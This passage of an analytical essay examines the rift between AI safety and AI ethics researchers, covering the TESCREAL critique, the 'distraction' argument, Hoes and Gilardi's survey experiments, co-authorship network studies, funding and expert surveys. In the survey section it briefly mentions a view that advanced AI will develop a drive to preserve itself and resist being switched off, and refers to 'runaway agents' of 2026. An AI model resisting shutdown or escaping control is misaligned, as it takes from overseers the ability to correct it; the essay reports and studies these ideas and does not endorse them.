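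Torres's definitions make this problem worse. The Truthdig article first describes a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the ideologies, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. Under the looser definition, a person linked to effective altruism and longtermism and another linked to extropianism and cosmism would both qualify, even if they shared no beliefs.

The authors answer that the two sides disagree about how to reach a future they both want. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and accelerationists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". That is a fair answer to why AGI appeals to people in Silicon Valley, but it doesn't help predict what they will do about it. In 2026, Andreessen's super PAC and another started partly with Anthropic's money spent millions of dollars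 against each other. The TESCREAL label also doesn't explain why Steve Bannon and Sanders want to stop superintelligence, since neither man wants a posthuman future.

#### Where a belief comes from

Another objection is that a belief's origin does not decide whether it is true. Galton also invented the statistical idea of correlation, and his fellow eugenicist Karl Pearson developed it. Researchers who look for racial bias in software use Galton and Pearson's methods, and nobody thinks this makes their results false.

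Besides criticising the intellectual ancestry of AGI, Gebru and Torres argue that pursuing it does harm now, because it produces systems that nobody can test properly, uses enormous resources, and lets companies call themselves safety organisations while they release unsafe products. But these complaints would be just as strong if transhumanism had no connection with eugenics.

The origins of a belief matter more when little else supports it. If people expected a machine god because they had lost their religion, as Torres suggests, they would have expected it whatever the evidence, so their confidence shouldn't persuade anyone. That is a good reason to discount forecasts from inside the movements, but not GPT-6 Astra's results on mathematics problems, which would be the same whatever OpenAI's founders believed.

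Torres is most worried about longtermism. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain at least 10<sup>58</sup> people living in computer simulations. If each of them counts as much as a living person, then reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> is worth as much as saving 10<sup>18</sup> lives, over 100 million times the number of people now alive. Torres fears that someone who accepts this arithmetic could justify almost any harm to people alive today. Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers treat such results as paradoxes to solve, and that large donors in the movement split their money between helping present and future people.

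Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts, and a calculation supports this. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction was 5 percent. Five percent of 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who accepts that estimate has reason to give AI very high priority even without considering future generations, but anyone who thinks the chance is close to zero has little reason to fear for people alive today.

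### The distraction argument

Critics make the charge of distraction more often than they spell it out. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, reconstructed it from articles and interviews by Gebru, the editors of Nature and others:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate discussions of policy and argue for regulating themselves.
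   - Companies direct public discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians concentrate their bills on AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the real harms of today's AI.
3. Talk of existential risk therefore distracts people from those harms.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the group is not neutral.

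Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was increasing. The researchers' best point is that ChatGPT could have caused both, by exciting investors and alarming other people. Executives also dominate policy discussions in other industries, where they usually play down dangers, as tobacco companies did. The researchers found little sign that politicians had turned away from present problems. President Biden's 2023 order covered present harms as well as catastrophic risk, and in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047.

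They are less convincing when they treat missing evidence as strong evidence against the charge. Nobody has measured how much investment came from talk of existential risk, but the valuation of Sutskever's company suggests that some did, since a promise of safe superintelligence appeals partly to people who fear the unsafe kind. California's record has also changed. In the autumn of 2025 Newsom signed SB 53 and then vetoed the No Robo Bosses bill, which looks like the displacement that critics describe, but he also signed the law on companion chatbots.

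Swoboda and colleagues also dispute the second premise. They argue that attention to one danger can increase attention to others, and that money for AI research can pay for work on more than one. They admit that some conflicts are real. For example, a developer worried about bias may put its effort into removing prejudice from the training data, which might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

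### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The samples were balanced for sex and political ideology, but all the participants had signed up with a company that supplies people for research, so they did not represent either country exactly.

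The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' articles would differ in subject but not in tone.

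Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: capability (how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it), likelihood (how likely the outcome was within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability in the first experiment. They realised that this question mixed likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and about all three in the third.

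The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some will seem to succeed by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
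|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
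| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more afraid of existential harm. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, mostly by amounts that chance could explain. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, those ratings should have fallen. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

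The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. The critics would have predicted this, because it means that bias or misinformation seemed less serious to people who had just read about extinction. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 barely misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and in practice it is no different from 0.049. The drop is also not tiny, at about 5 percent of the scale, compared with 7 percent for the largest increase in fear of existential harm.

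The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger, and this is the best reason to doubt it. But that experiment's estimate is imprecise. Working back from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 gives a plausible range for the true change, from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The experiments therefore make a large distraction effect on readers unlikely but don't rule out a small one. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is more accurate than their title.

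The ratings also did not force participants to choose between dangers, since they could give every one a 10. Distraction is about what people prioritize when their attention is limited, which a ranking or a decision about money would measure better. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks or sign a petition, but their published test of distraction relies on the three ratings. Participants read five headlines once. Years of coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it.

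In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and took the study as proof that the charge of distraction was false.

### Funding, official agendas and the press

The critics' charge was mostly about institutions, which can neglect a problem even if everyone in them still cares about it. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on research into AI discrimination, then moves $4 million of it to research on runaway systems. Its staff might rate discrimination as serious a problem as before, but the researchers who study it would lose 40 percent of their funding from the foundation.

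The available figures on funding do not show such a loss. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after extinction had become front-page news that spring. This raised its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, rose from about $114,000 a year to more than $440,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. Critics could still argue that these groups would have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and a few grants from one year are too little evidence to rule that out.

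The critics have a better case on official agendas, at least in Britain, although a single summit is limited evidence. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholar's reply to Nature's editorial against doomsday talk, notes that discussion of existential risk had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street in the months before the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

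Existential risk has taken up a small share of press coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compared news about AI in six regions. In Europe, 52 percent of articles dealt with risks to society, 34 percent with legal risks and risks to rights, and 9 percent with existential risks. No region had a larger share of articles on existential risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists gave tangible harms, such as misuse and misinformation, more prominence than researchers did.

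These percentages don't show what newspapers would have printed otherwise, though a comparison over time comes slightly closer. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles presenting AI in terms of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent after ChatGPT's release. Because coverage of danger grew overall, extinction could have gained space without taking any from discrimination or surveillance. But the researchers also noticed more references to "AI risks" that named no particular risk. Readers of those articles would learn that AI was dangerous, but not that a face-analysis program might misjudge them or that an employer's software might reject them.

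## Surveys and network studies of the researchers

AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together, and most of their papers never mention the other field. This is partly because they disagree about AGI and whether worrying about it is a distraction. The two communities also developed in different institutions, with different donors and places to publish.

### Who writes papers with whom

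Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the separation between AI safety and ethics researchers. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four cover general machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or safety. They kept papers containing at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "loss of control", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Many irrelevant papers passed this filter, so they used a language model to check whether safety or ethics was each paper's main subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

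Roytburg and Miller classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety and those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, with nearly 3,000 in each group. The other 609 papers matched both lists and counted as mixed. They classified each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers, and linked authors who had written a paper together. They left out everyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people.

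In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between two people from the same field. For every collaboration between the fields, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, roughly half of the collaborations would have been within a single field.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. This can't be right by their own definitions, because just over half of the 4,564 authors were mixed. A pure safety author could not have written with a pure ethics author, since their joint paper would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. The links between fields must therefore involve mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to one side or the other.

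The method also exaggerates the separation, because the same papers determine both an author's label and an author's links. Two people who have written only with each other always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this built-in match, so the comparison can't correct for it. A fairer test would label authors by their papers up to 2022 and count only their later collaborations.

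Another of their results suggests that the two fields are not completely closed to each other. They counted how many pairs of researchers were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-author steps. This was true of 16.9 percent of pairs from different fields, compared with 21.5 percent when the field labels were assigned at random. It was true of 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was more likely to be linked this closely to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

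### Why a few authors can matter

Losing one person can cut two fields off from each other, as a small invented network shows. In this network, five safety researchers have all written papers with one another, and so have five ethics researchers. Ana, a safety researcher, has also written one paper with Vera, an ethics researcher. A chain of co-authors therefore connects all 25 pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, and every chain runs through Ana and Vera.

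If Ana retires, none of the four remaining safety researchers has a colleague who can introduce them to somebody in ethics, yet the share of collaborations within a field barely changes, from 20 out of 21 to 16 out of 16. If one of the other safety researchers retires instead, the remaining four can still reach everyone in ethics. A second joint paper between two other people, one from each field, would have kept all 20 remaining pairs of safety and ethics researchers connected after Ana retired.

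In the real network, the best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 percent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. The top 5 percent were on 88 percent. The paper's abstract attributes the 88 percent figure to 5 percent of papers, but the calculation ranked authors.

These figures don't show that the connection is unusually fragile, because when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5 percent still lay on 86 percent of the chains. A few prolific people hold most networks of co-authors together, so nearly all of this concentration would exist without any split between safety and ethics. Removing the 200 best-connected authors was more informative. It raised the share of collaborations within a field from 83.1 to 89.7 percent, so prolific authors evidently work across the fields more than others do.

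Co-authorship also misses other ways in which ideas travel. A researcher can read, cite or argue with people she has never written with.

### What the papers say about the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for contact between AI ethics and AI safety research. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including unreviewed ones from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

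About 95 percent of the papers did neither to any significant degree. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "disengagement" and define it as a deliberate refusal to engage. That definition is too strong for most of these papers, because someone writing about a technique for detecting unusual inputs has no particular reason to discuss racial bias in hiring.

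The remaining 163 papers engaged with both fields. In 72, the concerns of both appeared together, with little argument about how they relate. Another 59 combined the two, and safety researchers wrote 38 of these. In the last 32, researchers rejected the other field's approach outright, and 26 of those papers came from ethics. In one, they objected that fear of losing control of AI assumes the systems work, when many do not. These numbers support the impression that AI ethics researchers are the more openly hostile side, but 26 papers are only about 1.5 percent of the ethics collection.

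The scores are only moderately reliable. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model's scores was fairly weak at first. It improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement was not independent. Critics of corporate capture would note that Kasirzadeh also works for Google DeepMind.

### How the two communities grew

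The safety community developed mostly outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Nick Bostrom brought his concerns into academic philosophy, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley to study AI that stays compatible with human interests. For years most academics still regarded the subject as fringe. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

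Both communities gained new institutions at about the same time. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists two founding conferences on beneficial AI, one in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and one at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The AI Now Institute opened in November 2017. The two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, began in 2018.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how the safety community recruits people and spreads its ideas. It examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In the typical career it sketches, a computer science student who wants to do good joins a reading group, where she reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She moves on to the forums, chooses a job at a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers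 in her spare time. At each step she meets people who share the same moral aims and the same beliefs about where AI is heading. She later advises a government, having learned both her values and her forecasts from this one community.

Money sped this up. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave large grants to effective altruist and longtermist projects. The fund collapsed with his cryptocurrency exchange within a year, but the community survived. Its most prominent funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which according to Transformer has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the magazine's criticism of the community more credible. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to enter the field, also lists the British government's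 AI Security Institute among the funders.

The table compares the two communities.

| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual roots | Philosophy of existential risk, effective altruism, machine learning | Social studies of technology, critical theory, applied ethics, machine learning |
| Early institutions | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley's centre | AI Now Institute, DAIR |
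| Where researchers publish | Unreviewed papers, company websites, the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, some conferences | AIES and FAccT, academic journals |
| Outside funders | Coefficient Giving and similar donors, AI companies, the British government | Foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, technology companies |

AI ethics was more established in academia than AI safety from the start. *AI Safety* (2024), an essay critical of the safety field, notes that the ethics journal AI & Society has existed for over 30 years. New safety researchers often train outside degree programmes, through fellowships such as MATS, which pairs them with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

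Each arrangement has drawbacks. Safety researchers publish quickly, which helps when a new model may make a result obsolete in months, but outsiders get less chance to find mistakes before a claim spreads. Transformer reports that language-processing researchers complain of newcomers from safety who "rediscover" existing methods because they ignore the academic literature. Friends who live and work in the same few buildings may also agree too readily. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a similar warning based on Ahmed's study and proposes a code that would require researchers to document their evidence and share it publicly. Ethics researchers go through slower review, and they still receive industry money despite their closer ties to universities.

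Ahmed and her colleagues have their own standpoint. Their article appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, and Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* is a discussion of that issue with its editors and Émile Torres, another contributor. Their standpoint may have encouraged them to see one coherent community where members see bitter disagreements, such as the one over Anthropic, but it doesn't make their description of the forums and prizes wrong.

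These habits also affect the network study. Roytburg and Miller excluded unreviewed papers, so they missed many of the safety researchers with the fewest ties to universities. This would lead them to understate the separation, but their labelling method leads them to overstate it, and nobody has worked out which error is bigger.

### Political leanings

Surveys of the communities that safety researchers come from contradict the idea that safety is the right-wing side of the argument. People sometimes assume that it is, and that ethics is the left-wing side, because Silicon Valley executives fund and employ many safety researchers.

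Rethink Priorities, a research group within effective altruism, surveyed about 2,500 members of the movement in 2019. About 72 percent placed themselves on the left or centre-left and about 3 percent on the right or centre-right. Readers of the forum LessWrong were less uniform. In its 2013 survey, about 35 percent of some 1,600 respondents called themselves liberal, 31 percent social democratic, 27 percent libertarian and 4 percent conservative. The libertarian minority would have agreed with Marc Andreessen about taxes and regulation in general.

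Both surveys are old, and people chose whether to answer. Many respondents were not American, and most were not AI researchers. Still, the resulting errors would have to be enormous to hide a right-wing majority among effective altruists. The safety camp's willingness to work with Steve Bannon or Republican legislators is therefore better explained by tactics, or by how much it fears AI, than by conservative sympathies.

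There is no comparable survey of AI ethics researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that scholars have studied the safety community more than the ethics one. People infer that ethics researchers are on the left from what they write about race, labour and corporate power, and this is probably correct for the best-known among them. If so, most people in both communities are on the left, and their quarrel is not mainly about which party to vote for. One difference is their attitude to the companies. A safety researcher may take a job at a leading laboratory to make its models safer, which many ethics researchers would regard as helping the wrong side.

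### What AI experts know about safety arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts what they believed about AI risk and how well they knew the ideas behind it. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

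Field found that beliefs tended to group into two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, people can always turn it off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", sufficiently advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The clusters group answers rather than people, and many respondents may hold some beliefs from each.

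Overall, about 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated but still worth studying.

Most respondents knew little of the safety literature. Field asked about four of its terms:

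- **The alignment problem**, the safety community's central worry. A third of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name.
- **Scalable oversight**, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The figure was 58 percent.
- **Instrumental convergence**, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. The figure was 63 percent.
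- **Coherent extrapolated volition**, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. The figure was 77 percent.

Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract misreports this as the share who had heard of it.

People who knew these terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But the link is often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, for example, had a −0.23 correlation with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief (0.23 squared).

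Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, just as believers in astrology know more astrological terms than sceptics do. Field's own experiment gives some evidence against his explanation. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, some of which argued that AI is dangerous, and their opinions hardly changed. But reading a short text is very different from knowing a literature, so the result is not conclusive.

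The sample can't support precise claims about groups. Judging by the average answers Field reports, it included only seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship he took part in. People interested in AI safety were probably also more likely to reply. The survey had no category for AI ethics researchers, so it compares safety researchers with other AI experts but not with people like Timnit Gebru. It also predates the test results and runaway agents of 2026, which may have changed many minds about self-preservation and off switches.

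### Did believers in fast progress leave the universities?

Dan Kagan-Kans attributed academics' doubts about AI partly to the most optimistic researchers having left for industry. If they did leave, this sorting would also affect panels of forecasters, whose median date for AGI depends on where the organisers recruit.

Someone who expects AGI within two years has a reason to avoid a six-year doctorate. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that such a person might think, "We can't be standing around writing." But companies also offer higher pay and more computing power, which attract researchers whatever their timelines. The average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university could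 supply. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers believe they have to work in industry to study the best models, although some employees there have little more access than academics do.

Field's survey offers a small test of the hypothesis. As Kagan-Kans would expect, academics agreed more than people in industry that AGI is too far away to worry about, averaging 3.18 against 2.93 on a five-point scale. But academics also agreed slightly more that existing methods can produce AGI, averaging 2.40 against 2.29. With only 14 people from industry, a difference would have to be about 0.8 points to be distinguishable from chance, so neither result is much evidence. The industry group also includes ordinary engineers, while the hypothesis is mainly about the few companies trying to build AGI.

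Safety researchers differed from both groups by much more, averaging 1.86 on the first statement and 3.57 on the second. This suggests that people's expectations about AGI are linked to what they research, whether or not they are also linked to where they work. Some people who expect AGI soon have left industry too, as Daniel Kokotajlo did.

To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to ask a large group of doctoral students when they expect AGI, before they choose their jobs, and ask them again several years later. If those who later joined AI companies had given a median of 2035 as students, and those who stayed in universities 2045, that would be evidence of sorting. If both groups had said 2040 as students and diverged only afterwards, their jobs would have changed their views, perhaps because company staff see unreleased models or spend their days with people who expect AGI soon.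 Comparing people who accepted an offer from an AI company with people who turned down a similar one would help to separate the influence of expectations from that of money.

Even a clear result would not show who is right, because the researchers who left may have understood the technology better than those who stayed, or they may have been more easily excited by it.

### Attempts at joint work

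The largest joint project is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government published in January 2025. According to Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, 100 experts from a combined total of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations contributed. They included Yoshua Bengio, Arvind Narayanan and Deborah Raji, who had tested face-analysis programs with Joy Buolamwini. The report covers chemical and biological attacks, which worry the safety community, and privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which concern ethics researchers more. Roytburg and Miller's complaint that it largely neglects bias and fairness is too harsh, because it has a section on bias. The report gave governments a shared summary of the evidence but made no policy recommendations, so the contributors did not have to agree on which danger to tackle first.

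Mozilla helped to organise the Columbia Convening, a smaller meeting specifically on how to make openly released AI safe, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) contains its proceedings. Krueger took part, as did Abeba Birhane, a prominent AI ethics researcher, and Amy Winecoff, one of Ahmed's co-authors. Open release suits such a meeting because it forces a choice between the fear that criminals will remove a published model's safeguards and the fear that keeping models secret will leave power with a few companies.

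The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has tried to create a permanent meeting place for safety and ethics researchers. It accepted Roytburg and Miller's paper for its second conference, in 2026. The two researchers praised the association but noted that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety and AI ethics research overlap most often on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. Safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow a set of preferences, and ethics researchers ask who chose the preferences and whether one set can represent people who disagree. About 30 percent of the 59 papers that combined the fields dealt with moral reasoning of this kind, compared with 10 percent of papers that stayed within one field.

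Joint work on engineering safeguards is much rarer, although the two fields' aims can conflict there. For example, some safety methods that reduce a model's abusive language also make it treat text about marginalised groups less fairly, which is an ethics problem. None of the 59 papers dealt with making models resist attack, while about one in five papers that ignored the other field did.
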